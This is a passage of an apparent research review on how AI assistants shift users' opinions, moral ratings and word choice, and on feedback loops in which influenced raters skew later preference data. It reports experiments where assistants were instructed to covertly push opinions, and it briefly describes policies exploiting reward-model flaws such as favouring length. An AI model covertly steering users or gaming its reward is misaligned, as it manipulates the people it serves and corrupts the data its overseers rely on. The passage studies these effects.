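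A survey after the task asked participants for their own opinion. Of those who had written alone, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. This effect is small, at 0.22 standard deviations, but it is a ten-point difference after a task of about six minutes. The critical assistant moved opinion by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction.

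Jakesch and colleagues asked participants only after the task what they had thought before it, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to it. These recollections had also shifted, by 0.14 standard deviations. If the assistant caused this shift, people partly misremembered their old opinion as closer to their new one, and asking users whether an assistant has changed their mind would miss some of the change.

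A second pair of experiments, by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, corrected this weakness. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes how 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools, some of them with suggestions from a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had programmed to favour testing. The people who received these suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. In the other experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with a biased GPT-4 assistant shifted toward the position it favoured, while the opinions of those without one did not change.

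In the first experiment, people who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing changed their views less than people who saw them as writing suggestions, so new information can't fully explain the shift. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted none of the suggested words. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, so those who accepted none probably disagreed with it more often than assistant users overall, which makes their shift harder to dismiss.

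Williams-Ceci offers several possible explanations for the shift. People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have written, as in the experiments on choice and cognitive dissonance. They may infer their opinion from their own text, or they may remember the assistant's arguments more easily when the survey begins. An effect of this last kind could fade within hours. The writing-assistant experiments measured only short-term effects, so it is unclear whether the shift lasts for weeks or grows with repeated use.

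### Warnings and labels

Most people did not notice the bias. In the 2023 experiment, 10% of those who agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed said its suggestions were unbalanced. Mor Naaman, who worked on both projects, calls the influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

Dolan reports that telling participants about the bias did not reduce the shift. Williams-Ceci and her colleagues warned some participants before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. They had expected this to help people who might not have noticed the bias, partly because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. Williams-Ceci now wonders whether a warning has to appear beside each biased suggestion.

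*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found a similar result with finished texts. Participants read a message about one of four policies, such as geoengineering or imports of medicines, that was labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human, or unlabeled. This is a weaker test of warnings, because the labels did not tell participants that the message was one-sided. Together, the two results suggest that an on-screen notice will not keep an opinionated assistant from influencing users, or the opinions that a developer later collects from them.

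### Whether ordinary assistants push opinions

All these writing assistants had instructions to take a side. The 2023 team chose a strong bias, and 86% of the full sentences its assistant suggested supported the intended view. With a single hidden instruction, the model began to support the writer's view whenever the writer argued firmly against the intended one, so the researchers inserted a second instruction before the latest sentence. An assistant without such instructions might therefore reinforce a person's existing opinion more often than change it.

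Ordinary models favor one side of many issues when a user asks for a whole text. *IssueBench* (2025) combined 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, with 3,916 writing requests adapted from real conversations to make about 2.5 million prompts. It found that issue biases are very common in current models, but it tested the models' texts, not their effect on readers. The missing experiment would give people an unaltered assistant with a known lean and measure their opinions before they use it and long afterward.

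Whether assistants make opinions more or less varied also depends on which way each one leans. In the 2023 experiment, the two assistants pushed people's opinions apart, so a population that used both would have become more divided. Opinions would converge only if most people used assistants that leaned the same way. That is plausible, since Jiang and colleagues found that different companies' models give similar answers, but none of the trials measured the variety of opinions across a population.

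### Moral judgements and deeper values

A person's opinion of school tests can change without any change in their values. Someone who learns that tests are fairer than they thought, for example, may support them because they already cared about fairness. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) claim in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that chatbots changed people's underlying values.

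In one study, 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one act, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot was instructed to change the person's judgement. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, a second chatbot talked about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs.

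Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, average ratings of the acts that the chatbot had tried to make them judge less strictly fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 at the follow-up. The chatbot had tried to make only 26 of them judge acts more strictly, and their average ratings of those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 at the follow-up. Average ratings in the neutral condition stayed about the same throughout.

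The design makes these numbers hard to interpret, for the same reason that Chen and Risen questioned Brehm's experiment with household goods. An unusually high first rating will tend to fall even if the chatbot's case for leniency has no effect, and an unusually low one will tend to rise. The neutral condition averages high and low first ratings together, so these shifts cancel out. Someone who rates an act twice within minutes can also remember the first rating, which would hide part of the shift until the follow-up. Teng and colleagues report that a supplementary analysis ruled out this explanation. Choosing the direction of persuasion at random would have avoided the problem.

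The neutral conversations didn't mention the act, so the experiment also can't separate the effect of the chatbot's persuasion from the effect of thinking about the act for five minutes.

Even if the chatbot caused the whole shift, it may have changed only people's judgements of particular acts, not their values. Someone who had come to care less about favouritism should also judge a new case of it more leniently, but the follow-up used the same eight acts and so couldn't test this. Ratings of how much punishment each act deserved moved inconsistently, and the overall effect on them had disappeared after two weeks. The researchers suggest that this is because the chatbot's instructions concerned only immorality. If so, the chatbot's influence was largely limited to the question it had discussed.

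Donations are a harder test of a model's influence than ratings. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to a charity. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI. Here too the researchers told the model to persuade, and specifically to explain what each donation achieves. Donors who respond to such facts may be acting on a concern they already had, so the experiment shows that a model can change behaviour but doesn't establish that it changes values.

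Kirk and colleagues also had their participants discuss moral dilemmas with the assistant each week and decide whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. They left the results for a separate paper. Because they assigned versions of the assistant at random and ran the trial for a month, those results could show whether an assistant's warmth makes people more open to its moral views.

### How far the tested assistants resemble ordinary ones

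To compare the doses in their trial with assistants in use, Kirk and colleagues used an AI judge to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour. The scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median model from 2025 matched a λ of 0.28. That is close to the moderate dose at which people in the trial found the model most engaging and became most attached to it.

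This makes the trial relevant to ordinary assistants, but the differences in the table are probably larger than those a user would experience when switching between two popular assistants in 2026. The table compares warm versions with versions that the researchers had made colder than the original Llama. The upward trend also doesn't prove that preference training made models warmer, since developers also write instructions about personality. Kirk and colleagues suggest that training on first impressions may explain the trend, which fits the ratings in their first session.

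In these experiments, GPT-4o's replies to the written disputes come closest to showing how a preference-trained model, given no special instructions, affects users. But Cheng and colleagues chose four disputes in which they knew the model disagreed with the human verdict, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about advice in general. A direct test of optimisation would give one group the reference model and another the same model after preference training, follow both for months, and then ask everyone to judge the same pairs of answers.

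## What happens when the next round of data comes from people the model has influenced

Developers keep collecting ratings after they release a model, and some of the new raters will have used the assistant trained on earlier ratings. If the assistant has changed their judgements, the new dataset partly reflects the old model's influence. How far this feedback loop can go depends on how strongly the assistant influences people and how training uses the ratings they then give.

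### Models that change their own training data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops an assumption made in most machine learning, that a model has no effect on the data it learns from. It defines a performative prediction as one that influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make itself wrong. A review with the same title (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that reports a clear road, which drivers then fill.

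Developers usually respond to shifting data by retraining. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the result as a cycle in which the developer fits a model, the model's release shifts the data, and the developer has to fit it again. If D(θ) stands for the data that appear after the release of a model with settings θ, each round chooses

next θ = the settings with the lowest average error on D(current θ)

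A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model.

In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, 60 of 100 people prefer answer A before any model exists, and for every ten points by which a model's prediction exceeds 50%, two more people come to prefer A. A model that predicts 60% therefore raises the actual share to 62%. After retraining, the model predicts 62%, which raises the share to 62.4%, and the process settles at 62.5%, a stable point where retraining no longer changes the prediction. An auditor who checked the final model against new data would find it exactly right, although only 60% preferred A at the start. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because data collected there give no reason to change the model.

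A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest error. In this example, a model that predicted 66.7% would have a slightly lower squared error than the stable one. It would overstate the actual share of 63.3%, but a more lopsided population is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore distinguish learning what people are like from steering them toward behaviour that suits the model. A developer who releases several versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the best ratings may be unintentionally selecting for steering.

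Repeated retraining settles down only if people don't react too strongly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges if the data's sensitivity to the model, multiplied by training's sensitivity to the data, is less than the curvature of the error (how steeply the error rises away from its minimum). Newer methods relax this condition. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) finds a stable mixture of models without assuming that similar models have similar effects, and it needs far fewer releases than earlier methods. These methods look for a model that fits the people it has influenced, which may not be the model those people would have wanted before it influenced them.

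### How optimisation can enlarge an accidental lean

Users of an assistant see answers rather than predictions, and optimisation can make those answers far more one-sided than the ratings behind them. A chance imbalance in the sample of raters can then become a real difference in the population's preferences. Suppose a population is evenly split between A and B, but the first sample of raters happens to favour A by 51 to 49. Suppose also that an assistant that always gave A would raise support for A by ten percentage points, and that less one-sided assistants would have proportionally smaller effects. The favourable writing assistant in Jakesch and colleagues' survey moved opinion by about ten points. With a β of 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equally often, the loop runs as follows.

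| Round | Raters who prefer A | Optimal assistant gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% |
| 2 | 52% | 69% |
| 3 | 54% | 82% |
| 4 | 56% | 93% |
| 5 | 59% | 97% |
| Settled | 60% | 98% |

If the first sample had favoured B by 51 to 49, the loop would have ended with 60% of people preferring B. Near an even split, optimisation multiplies any lean by 1/β, here 10, and users take on a fifth of the result. The lean therefore roughly doubles each round until the assistant almost always favours B. With a β of 1, the accidental lean would shrink to about a fifth of its size each round and die out.

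The example assumes ideal training, a single assistant and the same influence in every round. No one has established that these assumptions hold for a real product. Like Perdomo and colleagues' basic framework, the example also assumes that a given model always produces the same data, whatever came before it, so opinion would return to an even split if the developer withdrew the assistant. A loop can therefore keep a dataset skewed for years without changing preferences in the strict sense.

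### Choices made under an AI's prediction

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether people adjust their choices to an AI that claims to predict them. They ran four experiments with 1,305 people, based on a philosophical puzzle called Newcomb's paradox. Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if the AI predicted the person would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted they would take both. The contents are already fixed when the person chooses, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more.

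In one experiment, over 40% of people who believed that an AI had predicted their choice gave up a guaranteed dollar by taking only Box B, compared with 15% of those who believed that a random device had filled the box. Nobody had told the people in the AI groups what the AI had predicted or how accurate it was, and there was no working predictor. In hypothetical decisions about jobs and phone coupons, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI.

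The evidence that choices move toward the prediction comes from the last experiment. In it, 201 people played five rounds and learned the AI's prediction after each one. For half, the AI always predicted they would take both boxes, and over the rounds more of them did. For the other half, it always predicted they would take only Box B, and their choices showed no trend. Across both groups, the share of correct predictions rose from 51% to 59%, which Naito and Shirado describe as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

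Money could explain this result equally well. When the AI always predicted both boxes, people who took only Box B found it empty and those who took both earned $1, so people had a reason to switch even if they ignored the prediction. Naito and Shirado also believe that the AI changed how people reasoned rather than which outcome they preferred, because participants rarely said they chose an option because they liked it better. The experiments therefore show that a supposed prediction can affect a choice, but they provide little evidence about whether an assistant trained on people's past ratings makes their later preferences match those ratings.

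### A bias that grows between people and an AI

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) came closer to running the loop with real people and a real model. They showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces, each array for half a second, and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. They then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new arrays.

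The network amplified the bias because the answers were noisy. It had to give one answer for each array, and when the faces provide little information, the more common answer is the safest guess. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this with artificial labels. The network reproduced a 3-point lean toward "sad" when the labels were otherwise accurate, but it classified every array as sad when the labels were random with the same lean. Optimising against a reward model with a low β has a similar effect.

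Fifty new people then did the task, first alone and later seeing the network's answer after giving each of their own. Alone, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network, the share of "more sad" answers they gave before seeing its judgement gradually rose to 61% in the last block. When the researchers replaced the network with a second group of people who had studied the first group's answers, the bias did not grow.

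Part of the effect came from the label "AI". People who believed that the network's answers came from another person reached 55% in the last block, as did people who saw human answers labelled as AI. In another experiment, participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. An algorithm that always gave the correct answer improved their later estimates about as much as a biased one distorted them, but they noticed the biased algorithm's influence much less.

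Some of the findings extend to social judgements. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, produced white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After people saw these pictures, they picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32% before. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no significant change.

The face experiment covered only one turn of the loop, since Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on answers from the people the first had influenced. They also leave open how long the effect lasts. And because half the arrays really were sadder, they could tell a bias from a legitimate view, which is impossible when people rate how warm a reply should be. The experiment is still relevant to preference data because the network learned an error that people were correcting as they practised. The first group's bias was much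 larger in the first quarter of the task (57%) than afterwards (52%), but the network learned from all their answers and passed the error on to others.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The strongest claim about where such loops end is that a population can become permanently stuck with a false belief. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model of this. Each user repeatedly measures some fixed quantity, with random error, and reports a view to one AI. The AI pools the reports and tells everyone the result, and each user combines it with their own measurements. In a group of N, made up of one AI and N − 1 users, the group locks in an error if

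(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's view and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other party's evidence as being as good as one's own.

The cause is double counting, because users treat the AI's view as independent evidence although it already contains their own views. For example, an AI might give each of 100 users a weight of 0.11, and each user might give the AI the same weight. If each user reports one unit of confidence, the AI counts 0.11 units from each, or 11 in total. Each user then adds 0.11 of those 11 units, or 1.21. Each original unit has come back as 1.21 units, although nobody has measured anything new. After another round trip, it comes back as 1.46.

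If both weights were 0.9, one unit of confidence would come back as 0.81 after the first round and 0.66 after the second, so the echo would fade. When the product of the weights is above 1, the echo grows exponentially, while new measurements add confidence at a steady rate. The earliest measurements, including any random error in them, therefore outweigh everything people learn later.

Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold, the group has no chance of settling on the true value. (The theorem as printed concerns users' private estimates, but these depend only on their own measurements and always approach the truth, so it must refer to the combined views.) Any value other than the exact truth counts as false, and the theorem doesn't limit how far off the group will be. For 100 users with weights of 0.11, the model's equations imply a typical final error of only 2 to 3% of the error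 in a single measurement, because even the early evidence combines many measurements. With both weights at 1, the final error is still only about a tenth of a single measurement's. The theorem therefore shows that the group becomes overconfident and stops learning, which is a problem in itself, but not that it ends up badly wrong. The error would be large if most users started with the same mistake.

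The threshold may also be harder to cross than it looks. With a million users, it would be enough for both weights to be just above 0.001. But Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each person's view less weight in a large group. If training in effect averages users' views, λ₁ falls to about 1 divided by the number of users, and the product of the two weights and the number of users falls to about λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to give the AI more weight than their own evidence.

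The model describes beliefs about a fixed quantity that people can keep measuring, such as the age of the Earth. It fits preferences less well, because a preference for short replies, for example, has no true value that the group could get wrong. A similar loop could still preserve an early majority's taste, as in the example with the 51–49 sample, but calling the result an error would require some other standard. People also check facts elsewhere and talk to one another, and developers train models on tasks with verifiable answers. Qiu and colleagues accept that these forces may prevent lock-in and leave open how strong they are.

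### Lock-in among simulated agents

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in natural language. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary. The agents treated the authority as an expert, consulted it each round and updated their opinions according to a set level of trust.

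Over the rounds, opinions on all four topics became less varied and gathered near one end of the scale. Opinions about American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy began in two opposing camps but were almost uniform after 200 rounds. Some agents switched sides, and others adopted hedged versions of their earlier view.

Much of this follows from the simulation's design. One model played every agent, and each agent was instructed to consult a trusted source and update its beliefs. The agents received no new evidence that could counter the shift, and Qiu and colleagues want later simulations to include it. The simulation is useful because its agents also moved to extreme positions, whereas the mathematical model predicts only certainty about a number. Simply averaging the two camps' views would not produce that movement. The simulation doesn't establish that people would do the same.

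### What happened to users' messages after model updates

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations from a free website that gave users access to ChatGPT's models for about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, such as particular moral or political ideas, and arranged them in a tree with related concepts on nearby branches. They measured diversity mainly by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be in the tree. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

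If people and models narrow each other's views, diversity should fall over time. In messages about these value-related concepts, diversity fell for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers included all concepts, it fell for both models. They suggest that the increases may reflect users discovering more things to do with a chatbot, but they can't fully explain why the two models differ.

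They also tested whether the trend bent downward when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences, such as the gradual arrival of new kinds of users, should change smoothly, so a sudden bend on the day of the switch would suggest that the new version caused it. The main measure bent downward at all three switches they could examine, but for the last update to GPT-3.5-turbo, one alternative measure showed an upward bend.

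The mix of users may still have changed, because a new version can attract some people and drive others away. To reduce this problem, the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and compared each person's messages before and after updates. All six versions of this analysis showed a decline, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The GPT-4 data also have a four-month gap.

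Even a reliable drop after updates would not show that training had fed users' views back to them. OpenAI may not have trained on these conversations, though Qiu and colleagues assume that they resemble ChatGPT conversations in general. A new version also differs in ability, style and what it refuses to do, and any of these could change what people ask.

The measure covers which ideas people mention, not which side they take. A thousand users who argue for and against abortion would score as less diverse than a thousand who agree on everything but discuss many subjects. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't yet know why the drops occur. They recommend randomised experiments, which AI companies are in the best position to run.

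### One loop traced through words

Changes in vocabulary are easier to track than changes in opinion, because researchers can count words in ratings, model outputs and human speech. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that had become much more common in scientific abstracts and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. They found no sign that these words were unusually common in likely training texts or in any variety of English. A test with raters was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed suspicious of abstracts that began with "delve".

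Their second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), compared a small Llama model before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions and match preferences. In continuations of scientific abstracts, "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51 uses per million words. The researchers then recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire raters. Participants were asked to choose between two Llama-written abstracts of the same length and content, one with many of the words that had become more common after training and one with few. After the researchers excluded nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, the rest chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

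If the reference model is equally likely to produce either option, the formula for the optimal assistant turns a preference as small as 52.4% into 72% with a β of 0.1, and into more than 99.9% with a β of 0.01. Raters don't need to feel strongly about such words, or even notice them. Juzek and Ward suggest that people who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. If so, the task itself would have produced the preference.

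The evidence linking ratings to overuse is incomplete. "Nuanced" had the largest increase of any word, but people chose the word-rich abstract only 47% of the time when it contained "nuanced". The comparison of the two Llama models also includes the effects of supervised fine-tuning, which removed more variety than preference training did in Karouzos and colleagues' study of Olmo. Juzek and Ward removed abstracts containing "delve" and other notorious words before the test, so their result doesn't explain why models overused those words.

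Language models also appear to influence how people speak. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, since extended to April 2026, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged unscripted. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they used a blend of other words that had followed the same trend before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than expected. It didn't increase in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly so.

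An experiment with 496 people suggests that chatbots can directly influence the words people use. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud and used the chatbot's word 58% of the time, compared with 23% for the other synonym. Only 15 participants had noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary. The test took place in a single session, so it doesn't show how long people keep using the chatbot's words.

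Use of "delve", the best-known example, peaked around the middle of 2024 and later fell below the level expected without ChatGPT, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and by 35% in a general sample. By then many people recognised it as a mark of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than expected. A loop can therefore break when people notice it, but this is less likely for words that attract no attention.

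This is a change in word choice, and someone who says "delve" instead of "explore" may hold the same values and opinions as before. Yakura and colleagues ask whether ways of thinking might spread in the same way, but they can't tell from their data. Nobody has tested the last step either, in which people who have picked up a model's vocabulary rate its successor more highly for using it.

### Labels that are partly the model's own

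A model can influence the next dataset more directly by helping to produce the labels. The simplest case is an AI judge trained on earlier human comparisons. A developer who adds the judge's labels to those comparisons as new evidence makes the double-counting mistake that Qiu and colleagues model, even though no user has changed their mind.

People may also see an AI's suggestion before they settle on a label. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, participants could revise each answer after seeing the network's. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the network disagreed, compared with 11% when another person did. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer text A to text B, and an AI suggests A to all of them. If a third of the other 30 switch, as in the experiment, the count becomes 80 to 20, and the reward model learns a larger gap between the two texts' scores. Raters might switch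 less often, because comparing two texts at leisure is easier than judging faces after a half-second glance. A developer could measure how often they switch by asking for their answer before showing the suggestion and storing it separately.

Crowd workers paid by the task can save time by pasting both responses into a chatbot and copying its verdict without telling anyone. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected their online workers of doing something similar when writing answers, but a copied verdict of "A" is much harder to detect than a copied paragraph. These labels enter the dataset as human judgements, so the developer can't count them or give them less weight.

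Labels from an AI judge can be useful if the developer knows where they came from. On questions with a correct answer, a good suggestion from the model may improve a rater's work, as the accurate algorithm did in the experiment with moving dots. On questions of taste, which have no correct answer, a suggestion can only make raters agree more with the model, and a developer may mistake that agreement for better data.

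### Why repeated training can look like steady improvement

Repeated RLHF has produced more encouraging results. When an assistant trains against a fixed reward model for too long, it begins to exploit the reward model's mistakes, for example by writing long answers because the scores slightly favour length. Collecting comparisons between the assistant's latest answers exposes these mistakes, and retraining the reward model can correct them. In experiments on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated feedback, this exploitation tended to decrease over successive rounds, although each round brought a smaller gain. Restarting the assistant from the original model each round was reliable, while assistants trained from other starting points often failed to recover from early exploitation.

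These experiments measure progress against fixed preferences that the assistant can't influence. Under that assumption, each round brings the reward model closer to those preferences, so collecting more data is the right response. The result is consistent with the theory of performative prediction, which treats fixed preferences as the special case in which a model doesn't influence its data.

With real users, new comparisons may correct a reward model that overvalues length while also recording that users have grown used to long answers. Both changes will make the reward model agree better with the latest ratings. In the example that settled at 62.5%, the model's predictions matched the new data perfectly, and the developer could have learned that the original share was 60% only from people who had never encountered the model.

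## How researchers separate a change of preference from noise

Ratings can differ from one year to the next even if nobody's preferences have changed. If brief answers do better in a developer's second preference dataset than in its first, the difference could have any of at least seven causes, or several at once.

| Explanation | How it could help brief answers |
|---|---|
| Random answers | Luck favours them in a small sample, or raters who used to guess become more careful |
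| Ordinary drift | Brief writing becomes more popular for reasons unrelated to AI |
| The effect of being asked | Repeated comparisons lead raters to form an opinion about length |
| Exposure to models | Raters get used to an assistant that answers briefly |
| Different people | A new vendor recruits raters who are in more of a hurry |
| Different candidate responses | The newer model writes better brief answers |
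| A changed use of the rating scale | Raters give a 5 where they used to give a 4, although they like the answers no more than before |

Ordinary drift can be a real change of preference, but the training process doesn't cause it. The process would be the cause if people's preferences changed because they were exposed to models or because they were asked what they prefer.

Changing the raters can have a large effect in a small project. In the third round of annotation for *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator joined two returning ones. The new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the other two found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. If all three judged the same items, adding one person raised the average from 27% to 40% without anyone changing their mind.

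Larger groups are more stable. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) had 30 new people judge 30 of its items again, and the average ratings in the two rounds had a correlation of 0.98. That correlation would be the same if every average had risen by ten points, so it can't detect a uniform shift. The researchers also compared the spread of ratings and found no significant difference. A developer can therefore track a population with new raters each year if it recruits them in the same way, but it has to ask the same people again to find out who changed their preferences.

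### Why the flip rate understates a change in one direction

The flip rate is the share of people who choose differently the second time they judge the same pair of answers. In an invented example, 1,000 people judge one pair twice, and 600 choose answer A the first time. Between the two judgements, they either use an assistant that favours A or don't, and the table compares the two cases.

| | Without exposure | With exposure |
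|---|---|---|
| Switch from A to B | 60 | 30 |
| Switch from B to A | 60 | 130 |
| Flip rate | 12% | 16% |
| Choose A the second time | 60% | 70% |

Exposure raises support for A by ten percentage points but the flip rate by only four. It adds 70 switches to A and prevents 30 switches away from A, so A ends up with 100 more supporters. The flip rate counts switches in both directions, and that total rises by only 40 (70 added minus 30 prevented).

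Researchers should therefore compare how many people switched in each direction. If each of the 160 people who switched with exposure had been equally likely to go either way, the two counts would typically differ by about 13. A difference of 100 is far too large to be luck. With 50 participants and the same proportions, only eight people would switch, six or seven of them toward A, which would be weak evidence.

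Even a shift in one direction could come from a change in noise, because people who make fewer random errors move the recorded share away from 50%. The flip rate without exposure limits how much this can explain. If everyone has a fixed preference and answers wrongly with probability e, a person flips when exactly one of the two answers is wrong, so

2 × e × (1 − e) = 0.12

This gives an error rate of about 6.4%. With no errors, A's share would be 61.5%, so greater care could account for less than two of the ten points.

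The total number of labels can also stay stable while many individual labels change. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, asked 25 people to identify techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. In the texts they labelled twice, the annotators assigned 1,821 labels the first time and 1,816 the second, but on average they kept only 65% of the labels for each technique. Some of the switching was in one direction, since use of one label rose by 46% and use of another fell by 25%.

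### Asking the same people about the same answers

When the same raters judge the same items again, a change in their answers can't be due to different people or different candidate responses. Repetition also gives a baseline for how often answers ordinarily change. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants answered the same questions about who should receive a kidney in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order of presentation changing. They changed their answers to controversial cases about 10 to 18% of the time. Keswani and colleagues repeated pairs in a larger study of the same decision and also checked whether the rule behind each person's choices had changed.

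A developer can do the same with stored responses. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 17 of 29 cases (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. Some of the remaining cases may be ties rather than reversals, because people could also call the answers about the same. The result suggests that datasets should record how strong a preference is, though ten people are too few to establish the size of the difference.

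If the developer showed raters these pairs again after a year, a shift in preferences could not come from better candidate responses. But the old answers may look dated, and raters who are used to newer assistants might be choosing between two answers they now consider poor.

Most preference datasets don't allow such tests. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used datasets rarely include repeat ratings of an output by the same person, and often lack the varied wordings or dates needed for other checks. Researchers need repeated items in separate sessions to test stability over time, and equivalent items phrased differently to test the effect of wording. To find out whether raters interpret "helpful" differently, they need several items about the same quality and information about the raters, or they have to interview them.

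The time between sessions matters too. After ten minutes, people may repeat an answer from memory, and after a year, their preferences may have changed through ordinary drift. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) also warns that repeating annotations takes time and money, and that as annotation goes on, people tire and become more careless, more easily distracted and more likely to lower their standards.

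Asking the same people twice can't by itself show why they changed. Markiewicz and colleagues' annotators labelled 30 texts in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again. They became faster and more confident, and in interviews some said they had begun to notice manipulation in everyday conversation. The researchers take the results as evidence that annotation may make people more competent. But no comparison group labelled the 30 texts twice without the work in between, and the annotators attended a calibration session after the first round. That session, or reading the texts a second time, could have caused some of the changes.

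Markiewicz and colleagues also tested the quality of the labels by using them to teach language models. With 30 examples, a model matched the annotators' labels on the other texts slightly better when it was given the later labels than when it was given the earlier ones (0.536 against 0.521, where 1 is a perfect match). However, the annotators had also labelled those other texts after the calibration session, so the later labels may have helped because they reflected the same habits, whether or not they were more accurate.

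### Comparing people with different exposure

Researchers compare people who use the assistant under study with an unexposed group that doesn't use it but answers the same questions at the same times. Ordinary drift and the effect of being asked should move both groups equally, so researchers subtract the unexposed group's change from the exposed group's. If support for A rises from 60% to 70% with exposure and from 60% to 63% without it, the estimated effect is seven percentage points.

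Comparing groups works only if they would otherwise have changed in the same way, which random assignment makes likely. People who choose their own assistant may pick one that already suits their taste. Adding a group that answers only the final questions shows whether the first interview influenced later answers.

By 2026 it is hard to find people who have never used an AI assistant. Researchers can still randomly assign people to different assistants and measure the effect of one behaviour, such as brevity or warmth, rather than of AI as a whole. But the comparison won't measure the influence of any leaning that all the assistants in the trial share.

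A trial can also vary how strong a behaviour is. Kirk and colleagues tested five levels of warmth, after a preliminary test with 297 people confirmed that the model's warmth rose with the setting and its text stayed coherent. When outcomes change with the level, a general reaction to being in a study is an unlikely explanation, because participants at every level share it. Testing several levels also reveals effects that don't rise steadily, such as the greater appeal of moderate warmth.

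A dose effect can still be temporary, so researchers also need to test people after they stop using the assistant. Kirk and colleagues' single-exposure trial helps distinguish the effect of one conversation from that of a month of them. But people in the month-long trial also answered questions after every conversation, so a difference between the two trials could come from more exposure or from more questions. Comparing doses within the same trial avoids this problem.

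Companies usually release a model without a randomised trial, but researchers can look for a sudden change in users' behaviour on the release date, as Qiu and colleagues did with WildChat. This design has two weaknesses. The release may change who uses the service, and slow influence is hard to detect because a taste that develops over six months looks much like ordinary drift. A company could avoid both problems by randomly choosing which users receive a new model first and tracking both groups, including anyone who leaves.

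### Simulating the drift that would have happened anyway

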